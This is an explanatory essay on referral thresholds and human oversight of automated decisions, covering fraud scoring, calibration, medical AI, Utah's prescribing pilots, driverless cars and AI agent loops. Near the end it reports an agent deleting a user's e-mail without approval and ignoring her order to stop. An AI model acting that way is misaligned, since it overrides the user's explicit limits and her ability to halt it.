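Suppose a missed fraud costs the bank 100 euros, a wrongly blocked customer costs 20 and a review costs 2. Suppose also that the reviewer is always right. If p is the probability of fraud, the expected costs are:

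approve = 100 × p

block = 20 × (1 − p)

refer = 2

The bank approves a payment when p is below 0.02 and blocks it when p is above 0.90, because in those ranges each action costs less than a review. It refers the rest to a person.

| Probability of fraud | Approve | Block | Refer | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00 | 19.80 | 2.00 | Approve |
| 5% | 5.00 | 19.00 | 2.00 | Refer |
| 50% | 50.00 | 10.00 | 2.00 | Refer |
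| 95% | 95.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | Block |

If the bank had no reviewers, it would approve the 5% payment and start blocking at about 17%, where approving and blocking both have an expected cost of 16.70 euros. A review that costs more than this is never worth paying for.

The engineer C. K. Chow studied such rules for character recognition in 1957 and analysed them further in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). In the simplest version, each mistake carries a penalty of 1 and each referral a penalty of c. According to *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a system choosing between two answers should refer a case when the probability of either answer lies between c and 1 − c. If c is 0.2, the system decides alone when that probability is below 20% or above 80%. The penalty for a referral can also vary from case to case, as in *Regression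 with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). For example, a bank might accept more risk at night, when few reviewers are working.

### Better models and worse reviewers

If 50 of 1,000 payments are fraudulent, a crude model that gives every payment a 5% chance of fraud is correct on average. But the rule then refers all 1,000 payments to a person, which costs 2,000 euros.

A more accurate model separates the same payments into 900 with a 1% chance of fraud, 60 with a 5% chance and 40 with a 95% chance. The bank now approves the 900, refers the 60 to employees and blocks the 40. It loses 900 euros to nine missed frauds, pays 120 euros for reviews and loses 40 euros by blocking two honest customers. The total is 1,060 euros, about half as much as before, and employees review only 6% of the payments.

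The bank also misses nine frauds that the reviewers would have caught with the crude model. Finding them would mean reviewing 900 payments for 1,800 euros, twice what the frauds cost. A customer who loses money may still think the reviews worthwhile, and the comparison depends on whether the bank's figure of 100 euros per fraud includes the customer's losses.

Referring more cases also has diminishing returns, as *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) notes in its account of Chow's work. The system refers the most doubtful cases first, so each additional referral prevents fewer mistakes on average.

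If a review costs 5 euros instead of 2, the bank refers only payments between 5% and 75%. Mistakes by reviewers narrow the range too. Suppose a review costs 2 euros, but reviewers miss 10% of frauds and wrongly block 5% of genuine payments. The expected cost of a referral is then:

refer = 2 + 0.10 × 100 × p + 0.05 × 20 × (1 − p) = 3 + 9p

The bank should now refer a payment to a person only if its chance of fraud is between about 3.3% and 59%. The upper threshold falls a long way because a reviewer may let a real fraud through even when the payment is very suspicious. A payment with an 80% chance of fraud used to go to a person, but blocking it automatically is now cheapest.

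### Checking the probabilities

All these thresholds depend on the model's probabilities being accurate. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen, so that about 5% of the payments it gives a 5% chance of fraud turn out to be fraudulent. To measure calibration, engineers group cases with known outcomes by predicted probability and compare each group's average predicted probability with how often the event occurred.

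Suppose the bank tests its sharper model on another 1,000 payments and finds the following:

| Stated probability | Payments | Frauds found | Actual rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 27 | 3% | 2 points |
| 5% | 60 | 6 | 10% | 5 points |
| 95% | 40 | 32 | 80% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error, a common summary, averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Here it is 0.9 × 2 + 0.06 × 5 + 0.04 × 15, or 2.7 percentage points. Despite this small average, the bank is handling two of the three groups wrongly. The first group's real risk is 3%, above the 2% threshold, and the last group's is below 90%, so the bank should refer both to a reviewer. The middle group has a larger gap than the first, but it does no harm because those payments belong with a reviewer either way.

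Engineers can often correct such errors by fitting an adjustment on past cases, for example one that raises a 1% estimate to 3%. The adjustment needs recent cases with known outcomes, and it doesn't help the model tell frauds from genuine payments. The crude model that rated every payment at 5% was almost useless because it couldn't tell them apart, even though it was perfectly calibrated.

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says exact probabilities are impossible to get in practice. The same paper says it has worked better on real data to try different pairs of thresholds on past cases and keep the pair with the lowest total cost. Another remedy for poor probability estimates, described in *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), is to set separate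 thresholds for different classes.

### When the model is confident and wrong

Testing on past payments can't protect the bank from a new kind of fraud. Suppose thieves learn to copy each customer's usual shops and amounts. The model gives their payments a 1% chance of fraud because similar payments used to be genuine, so the system approves them and no reviewer sees them. This is distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the cases a model meets in use. It makes the referral rule fail because the rule relies on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty.

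A model's confidence can even rise as a case becomes less like its training data. Suppose the earlier loan model has learned weights of −2 for the starting level and 4 for the share of income that goes to debts. A borrower with a share of 0.6 has z = 0.4 and a 60% chance of default. If a clerk types 60 instead of 0.6, z becomes 238 and the predicted chance of default rises to almost 100%. No borrower in the training data had a share near 60, but the formula has no step that checks for this.

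The bank can catch this typing error by refusing any share outside a plausible range. Photographs and text need subtler checks. Some methods measure how far a case lies from the training examples in the network's internal features, and others refer a case when several separately trained models disagree. Li and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that many such checks have a basic flaw. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns only what separates the two, so it may confidently call an aeroplane a cat if the picture contains features it associates with cats. A network can also be unsure about a familiar kind of picture, such as a cat in poor light, so uncertainty doesn't always mean that a case is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues find that larger models and more data don't remove the problem.

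The same difficulty arises in theory. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) expresses the ideal referral rule in terms of the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. The bank can estimate that gap for familiar payments from their outcomes, but it has no outcomes yet for a new type of fraud.

Random checks don't depend on the model's confidence. Among 500 randomly chosen approved payments, reviewers should find about five frauds if the 1% estimate is right and about 25 if the true rate has risen to 5%. The 500 reviews cost 1,000 euros and most find no fraud, so a bank that weighs costs only one payment at a time would never order them.

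### A sepsis warning in different hospitals

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, the American medical records company Epic released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of developing it, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. A score above a set threshold alerts staff, so the threshold affects which patients get extra attention, but the model doesn't treat anyone itself.

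Wong and colleagues tested this model at the University of Michigan in 2021. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that it had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. At the threshold used in the study, only 12% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. It flagged 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, although doctors could still notice the illness in the others without an alert.

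Elsewhere, AUCs ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Distribution shift between hospitals probably explains only part of this variation. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, also suspect the model's design. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, and doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection.

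The second version of Epic's model, released in 2022, performed better than the first at every site in the 2026 study. The study covered 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, each of which had adjusted the model to its own past patients. AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version, while more than 100 still used the original.

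Even so, the same score meant different things in different places. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to start sending alerts at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could start at 37. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold, it would catch fewer than 60%.

A higher AUC didn't always mean more useful alerts. MetroHealth in Ohio had the highest AUC, 0.92, but only 20% of the patients flagged there had sepsis. At Oregon Health & Science University, the AUC was 0.85, but 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, because the condition was over three times as common among the patients studied there. False alarms are inevitable when almost everyone is healthy, or when almost every payment is legitimate.

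The study also leaves out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour, before a blood count was available, because the model's early scores are unreliable. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Staff had to recognise their illness without a usable score. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients.

### One reader or two for a mammogram

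In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether software could decide which mammograms needed two readers. It randomly assigned women to standard double reading or to reading with Transpara, an AI system that scores each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that examinations with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those with a score of 10 went to two.

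The software also helped the radiologists while they read the images, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The trial therefore can't separate the benefit of sorting the examinations from the benefit of this help.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an early analysis of the first 80,033 women. Radiologists using AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052). They called back 2.2% of women for further tests when using AI and 2.0% without it. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

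The difference was clearer in the analysis of the full trial, which found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Sending every examination to a single reader would have halved the workload, so the examinations that the software sent for a second reading used up only a small part of the possible saving.

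Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The panel thinks the extra cancers mattered, since most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. A more direct test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. In results from 2026, the AI group had 12% fewer of these. The trial aimed to show that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse, and the reduction was too small to rule out chance. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, and specificity, the share of healthy women it cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

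These results support using the software to assign second readers, but they don't show that it could replace the first reader. In a separate study of Norwegian screening records, *Performance across different versions* found that the version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected. The other 12.9% scored 9 or lower, so a programme that automatically cleared women with those scores would have missed cancers that people found. A newer version raised the share scoring 10 to 93.5%, but it did no better on interval cancers, just under half of which scored 10 with each version.

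### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a system that checks photographs of the retina without a specialist reading them. The result is either that the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist, or that the patient should be tested again in 12 months.

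Abràmoff, Lavin, Birch and colleagues (2018) describe the study behind this decision in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinal disease at ten ordinary clinics. Clinic staff photographed the patients' eyes, and the system checked whether the pictures were good enough before giving a result. For comparison, experts at a specialised centre graded a more detailed set of photographs and scans.

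Among the 819 people with both results, the system's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the team had set beforehand. It could give a result for 96.1% of patients. Rejecting a blurred photograph is a simple form of referral. Unlike referral based on a fraud model's probability, it doesn't depend on how confident the system is about the disease.

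Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease. At these rates, the system would send 87 of them to a specialist and tell the other 13 to return in a year. It would also send about 84 healthy people to the specialist. The specialist can correct those 84 mistakes, but nobody automatically reviews the 13 missed patients. The system's autonomy therefore matters most when it finds nothing wrong. In MASAI, by contrast, a radiologist looked at every mammogram, however low its score.

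### Prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026, Utah allowed a company called Doctronic to test an AI system that renews prescriptions. The state temporarily set aside some of its licensing rules for the trial. When a patient asks for a renewal, the system checks the medication, asks about side effects and looks for interactions with other drugs. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new treatment or change an existing one.

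The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases of the trial. In phase one, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In phase two, a clinician reviews renewals soon after the system issues them. In phase three, the system renews prescriptions on its own and clinicians check a random sample. According to Healthesystems, phase one covers the first 250 patients and phase two the next 1,000, with a review of every decision. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases. It also reports that the trial was still in phase one after seven months, so the system was not yet prescribing on its own.

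Some of the referral rules depend on the drug. The list has about 190 common medications and leaves out controlled substances, injections and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. For three drugs that reduce clotting, it proposed that the system ask about signs of bleeding, recent painkiller use and planned operations, and refer the request to a physician if any answer is "yes". The reasoning is the same as for the bank's thresholds, because a mistake with these drugs can be far worse than the burden of a review.

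The memorandum also describes a weakness that no confidence threshold can fix. The system may see only a record of which drugs pharmacies have supplied. That record might not show a new kidney disease, a pregnancy or a doctor's decision to stop the drug, so a complicated case can look routine. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full medical records or have a free video appointment, but didn't want to require this. It cites an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, so a strict requirement could exclude many of the people the trial is meant to help.

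In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information for the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals too cautious. A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned and usually found no need for more information. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

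At these rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommended renewals, including about 22 that neither physician would find appropriate. In phase three, a random check of 10% would catch about two of these, after the prescriptions had gone out. These renewals wouldn't necessarily harm anyone. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a page on the trial's progress, says that the disagreements reported in the trial's early months carried at most a "minor-to-moderate risk" and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. But the sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

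The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the state had made it, and in April it asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. The state refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. That review is a good reason to consider phase one reasonably safe, but it is little evidence that phase three would be, because most patients would no longer have that protection.

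In October 2026, Utah went further and let a company called Nolla Health use AI to write first-time prescriptions for acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the trial covers eight creams and gels, which carry much less risk than many other drugs. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400, the system sends prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10% each month. If one prescription in 200 were wrong, a monthly check of 100 out of 1,000 would miss all the mistakes about 60% of the time. The state also approved trials by two other companies, one for renewing prescriptions and one for planning pelvic floor therapy. Both need written approval from regulators before they can reduce human oversight.

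## Driverless cars as a test of autonomy

A driverless car's software has to keep driving safely while a person considers a question, because a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 14 metres every second. A bank, by contrast, can hold a doubtful payment until a clerk has looked at it. Driverless cars also have a longer public record than any other machine that moves among people without an operator on board. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and American companies that run such cars have had to report their crashes to the federal government since 2021.

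### Who has to deal with trouble

SAE International, an engineers' association, divides driving automation into six levels.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or brakes for a moment in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Watches the road constantly |
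| 3 | Drives by itself in certain conditions | May look away, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Drives by itself in certain conditions and stops safely if it can't continue | Nothing, as long as the car stays within those conditions |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 is the important one for human intervention. A Level 3 car that reaches roadworks it can't handle alerts the driver to take over. If the driver needs ten seconds to put down a book and understand the situation, a car moving at 60 kilometres an hour travels another 167 metres. A Level 4 car may have nobody on board who can drive, so it must reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself, usually by pulling over. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) writes that if one of his company Aurora's driverless trucks requests help and no one responds, it should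 make a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the freeway.

The levels describe who is responsible for what, not how well a car drives, so a Level 4 system can still drive badly.

### One journey

Suppose a driverless taxi is travelling at 40 kilometres an hour towards a parked van, and a cyclist is riding between them. The taxi's cameras record colours and shapes, and its radar measures how fast objects approach or recede. Many driverless cars, including Waymo's, also have lidar, which sends out laser pulses and times their return. A pulse that returns after 200 billionths of a second has travelled 60 metres, so the object is 30 metres away.

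The car's computer combines these measurements and identifies the objects, including the van and the cyclist. It tracks each one to estimate its speed and direction. It also compares what the sensors detect with a stored map of lanes, kerbs and traffic lights to locate the car more precisely than satellite navigation can.

The next stage predicts what everyone else will do. It might give the cyclist a 90% chance of swinging out around the van and a 10% chance of stopping behind it. The planning stage then compares possible paths for the taxi, such as overtaking at once or slowing down and following. The taxi needs about 16 metres to stop from 40 kilometres an hour, but only about 10 metres from 30, if it brakes hard after a half-second delay. Slowing early adds a few seconds to the trip but leaves room to stop if the prediction is wrong. Finally, the control stage turns the chosen path into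 steering and braking, and the cycle repeats several times a second.

Developers train the detection and prediction stages on examples, while control relies largely on conventional engineering formulas. Planning used to consist mostly of written rules, but developers now train more of it. Tesla trains a neural network to turn camera images into driving commands with few separate stages. All of this runs on computers in the car. The car uses its network connection for ride requests, software updates and advice.

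Driving software can have correct information about its surroundings and still drive badly. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a test of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program, in simulated traffic on rented cloud computers. The simulator gave the planning software the correct position of every object and the state of every traffic light, so detection errors couldn't cause crashes. The simulated car still crashed about once every 240 miles, over 2,000 times the rate for an average human driver. That figure applies only to Autoware and depends on how realistically the simulated road users behave.

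### How a whole fleet learns

Each car records its sensor data as it drives, and engineers search the fleet's recordings for difficult or unusual moments. For detection, people or larger models label the objects. These models can also use later images, so they may recognise a distant shape from a picture taken two seconds afterwards. Prediction needs much less labelling, because the recording shows what a cyclist did next. Language models get the same advantage from text.

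Engineers then train a new version and test it on recorded and simulated situations. In simulation, they can change a real event, for example by making the cyclist swerve half a second earlier, and run it thousands of times without endangering anyone. Once the new version passes, the company can send it to every car, so one taxi's difficult encounter can improve how thousands of others drive. People still decide which events matter and whether the new version is good enough to release.

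### The crash record

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. It also reports that they had 82% fewer crashes with any injury, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death, than the number estimated for human drivers over the same distance in those areas. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

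The percentages correspond to about 183 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and about three serious ones instead of 58. Assuming the human figures are exact, the 95% intervals, which account for chance alone, are roughly 79% to 85% for the reduction in injury crashes and 85% to 99% for the reduction in serious ones.

These figures are Waymo's own, although the company publishes the underlying data and its researchers have described the method in peer-reviewed papers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made a separate comparison. Its preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways.

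The main difficulty was that driverless car companies had to report even tiny scrapes, while people often don't report real crashes. The three researchers therefore read each incident's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Across all companies, only 22% of 736 incidents met this standard, including those marked "maybe". Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of them.

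| | Waymo's comparison | IIHS comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| All crashes worth reporting to police | Not a main measure | 68% fewer (60% to 75%) |
| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer (about 79% to 85%) | 81% fewer (68% to 89%) |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% fewer (about 85% to 99%) | No separate rate |

The close agreement on injuries is partly luck, because the two human benchmarks differ a lot. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS's is 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its taxis spend most of their time, while IIHS used the average for the whole urban area. Waymo also raises the police figures because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that increase, its overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Both methods show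 a large reduction, but its size depends on which streets they include and whether they count unreported crashes.

Waymo's injury figures are also lower because almost half the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside to get hurt. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. Empty cars can't explain the whole difference, since crashes in which any vehicle's airbag opened also fell by 82%, and a Waymo's airbags open whether or not anyone is sitting there.

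Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that critics object to comparing new cars full of expensive sensors with all human drivers, who include drunk people and owners of very old cars. It also reports a warning from Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University that combined safety figures can hide unusual failures and traffic jams. An insurance study that Waymo cites partly addresses the first objection. It found that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than human drivers of recent models. However, the reinsurer Swiss Re conducted the study with Waymo, and there is still no good public comparison with sober, attentive drivers.

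The types of crash give some idea of where the benefit comes from. In the IIHS sample, Waymo cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo cars only 40% less often than into the back of human-driven cars, and that difference could be due to chance. A careful driving program can keep its distance from the car in front but has much less influence on the driver behind.

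### Too few miles to settle the question of deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied. This is weak evidence of safety, because human drivers in the same areas were involved in only about one fatal crash per 45 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would still have a 33% chance of no fatal crashes over the same distance.

At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. Waymo's cars have been in at least one. *Data*, an article on the Arizona news site Tucson.com, describes how a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell onto the road and died after another car hit him. If that were the only fatal crash, the 95% interval for Waymo's expected number would end at 5.6, just below the human figure. A second, even one in which the software did nothing wrong, would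 raise that limit to 7.2, and the difference could then be due to chance.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a significant difference. It counts them under "serious injury or worse". It has also reconstructed past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results make fewer deaths plausible, but the simulations covered only crashes that human drivers had, so they can't reveal new kinds of crashes that the software might cause.

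### What is known about Tesla

Tesla has run a robotaxi service in Austin since June 2025. At first, an employee who could stop the car sat in the front passenger seat, but in January 2026 Tesla began offering some rides without one. Outsiders cannot make a comparison like Waymo's for Tesla without knowing how many miles its cars have driven unsupervised. According to Teoh and colleagues, companies other than Waymo publish no mileage or only very limited figures, and no national rule requires them to report it.

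Researchers can still compare types of crashes without mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for all companies that filed federal reports from 2021 to 2024, before Tesla's taxi service began. But this method can't show which company crashes more often per mile. If six of one company's ten crashes happened at intersections, it has the same share of intersection crashes as a company with 600 out of 1,000.

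Tesla also sells a driver-assistance system called "Full Self-Driving", which requires constant human supervision and is therefore Level 2. Miles driven with that system provide little evidence about how safe a Tesla is with nobody at the wheel, because drivers prevent some crashes.

### Advice from a distance

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the people who help their vehicles remotely. Waymo (2026) said that about 70 such assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. About half work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in two cities in the Philippines.

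Waymo explained in its letter to the senator that these assistants don't watch the cars continuously. When the software encounters something ambiguous, it sends a request to an available assistant, who may check whether a passenger has left the car dirty, answer a question about the scene or suggest a path around an obstacle. Meanwhile, the car keeps driving itself, and it can reject the suggestion. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers.

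In remote driving, a person directly controls the steering, brakes or speed, so it depends much more on a fast connection than remote advice does. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car moves about two metres during the shorter delay and three and a half during the longer, so a remote driver would be responding to an out-of-date image. A car that checks each piece of advice against its own sensors can tolerate the delay better.

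The companies draw the line in different places:

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants on duty | About 70 (February 2026) | Undisclosed |
| Location | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Austin and Palo Alto |
| Usual help | Information and suggested paths | Advice, changes of path, short moves forwards or backwards |
| Direct control | No remote driving. A tool can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, but Waymo had used it only in training | As a last resort, at up to 10 mph |

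The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants step in. Waymo's staffing sets an upper limit on the help its cars receive. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week. Waymo gave about 400,000 rides a week at the time, so the assistants could spend an average of less than two minutes on each ride, even with no pauses between requests. That is far less human work than a taxi driver does, but it could still include a decision the car couldn't have made alone.

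Driverless operation removes the person who makes thousands of small driving decisions on each trip, but people still do a good deal of other work. A senior Waymo team in the United States talks to police after crashes and arranges towing, and Tesla's field staff recover cars that can't move. Mechanics repair the cars, depot workers clean and charge them, and professional drivers help test the technology.

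### When stopping was the wrong action

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, which dragged her about six metres under the car. Cruise stopped driverless operations that month.

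The car was carrying out the procedure that is supposed to make a Level 4 vehicle safe without a driver. Pulling over is usually a good response after a minor collision, but it depends on the car correctly detecting what it has hit and, if it is a person, where they are now. A human driver who felt the impact would probably have got out to look.

### Passing a school bus

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus extends its stop sign to let children cross. In 2025, Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin drove past such buses. Waymo updated its software and in December issued a recall of about 3,000 cars, which it carried out by sending a correction over the network. Austin's school district reported further violations after the update.

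In another case, cited by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, federal crash investigators found that a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a human remote assistant gave it incorrect information. The companies had all assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. That protection works when the car can detect the danger itself, such as a cyclist in the suggested path. It works less well when the car has requested help because it can't interpret the scene, since it then has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

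### Too many questions at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo cars stopped at intersections and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. The software could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 such intersections that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a human assistant first, and a rush of these requests caused long delays.

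A small team of assistants copes easily on an ordinary day, when requests are spread out, but a power cut gives all the cars the same problem at once. If 700 cars send a request at the same moment and 70 assistants need 20 seconds for each, the last car waits over three minutes, perhaps in the middle of a junction. One assistant for 43 cars is therefore enough only if the cars rarely need help at the same time.

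Stopping is also a poor fallback when hundreds of driverless cars do it in the same part of town. Each car may be at low risk of a crash, but together they delay buses and fire engines, and injury statistics record almost none of this disruption.

### What the operating limits contribute

A company that runs Level 4 cars chooses the roads, areas and weather in which they may drive, known as the operational design domain. This reduces the risk of distribution shift, because developers can map the streets and test the software on common local situations before they remove the driver. The software can also reject a trip outside the area, which is much easier than detecting partway through that it can no longer interpret the road.

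The limits can shrink as well as grow. During the IIHS study period, Waymo's driverless cars didn't use freeways. The company later added them, then paused freeway service in May 2026 because its cars needed to handle construction zones better, as *Data* reports. Managers at Waymo could prevent the problem by stopping all freeway trips until engineers had fixed it, without having a person supervise each trip.

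Part of the good safety record therefore comes from choosing where to drive, which lets Waymo avoid places where its software is untested, while human drivers have to cope with whatever road they are on. Easy streets alone don't explain the record, since both comparisons use human drivers from the same areas and exclude freeways, and Waymo also adjusts for the districts it serves. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, concludes that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

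Driverless cars can meet unfamiliar situations even within the areas where they are allowed to drive. The power cut, the school buses and the injured pedestrian were all inside such areas. In those cases, the car needs a safe response of its own or a person who can answer correctly and in time. Expanding to new areas also brings conditions that the existing record doesn't cover. The five areas in Waymo's figures get hardly any snow, so the 271 million miles driven there provide almost no evidence about driving in snow.

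## How AI agents carry out long tasks

Unlike a driverless car, which does the same job on every trip, an AI agent gets a different goal with each request and has to work out for itself the steps to reach it, possibly hundreds of them.

Suppose a bank employee asks an agent to suggest which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. The agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it, which developers call a harness or scaffold. The harness gives the model her request and a list of tools, such as "list messages", "open message", "archive", "delete" and "ask the user". The model can only produce text, so it uses a tool by writing a command, which the harness carries out.

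1. The model reads the request and writes a command to list the newest 50 messages.
2. The harness runs the command and adds the list to the text the model has read so far.
3. The model runs again on this longer text. One subject line, "Re: invoice", is unclear, so it writes a command to open that message.
4. The message shows that the invoice is still unpaid. The model had planned to suggest deleting it, but now puts it among the messages to keep.
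5. The model finds 200 old audit reports and can't tell whether the employee still needs them. It can ask her or make an assumption.
6. After the last message, the model writes its suggestions without another command, and the harness stops.

The loop handles every command the same way. If the model writes "delete" instead of "open", the harness deletes the message unless someone has restricted that tool or withheld it from the agent.

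### Keeping track of the work

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. An inbox of 5,000 messages averaging 500 tokens each would contain 2.5 million tokens. Just 400 of those messages would fill a 200,000-token window, even without counting the model's own commands.

To deal with this, harnesses can replace the older text with a summary, or let the agent save notes, such as "first 400 messages done, keep everything from the auditors", in a file to reread later. An agent can also start sub-agents, each with its own loop and context window. Twenty sub-agents could each read 250 messages and send back a short list, so the main agent never has to read the messages themselves.

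Each method can lose important details. A summary may leave out a restriction, and a sub-agent has only the information the main agent passes to it.

SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) gives a probably accurate account of an agent deleting e-mail without approval. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave an open-source agent called OpenClaw access to her e-mail. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent seems to have lost the instruction to wait when it compressed its context. It started deleting messages and continued when she told it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer it was using.

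Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, and it replied that it did and that it had broken the rule. This reply is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model's account of its own reasoning can be false.

### How errors add up

If a single mistake ruins a task, and each of its 100 steps independently has a 99% chance of success, the whole task has about a 37% chance of success (0.99^100). If each step has a 99.9% chance, the whole task has about a 90% chance.

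| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

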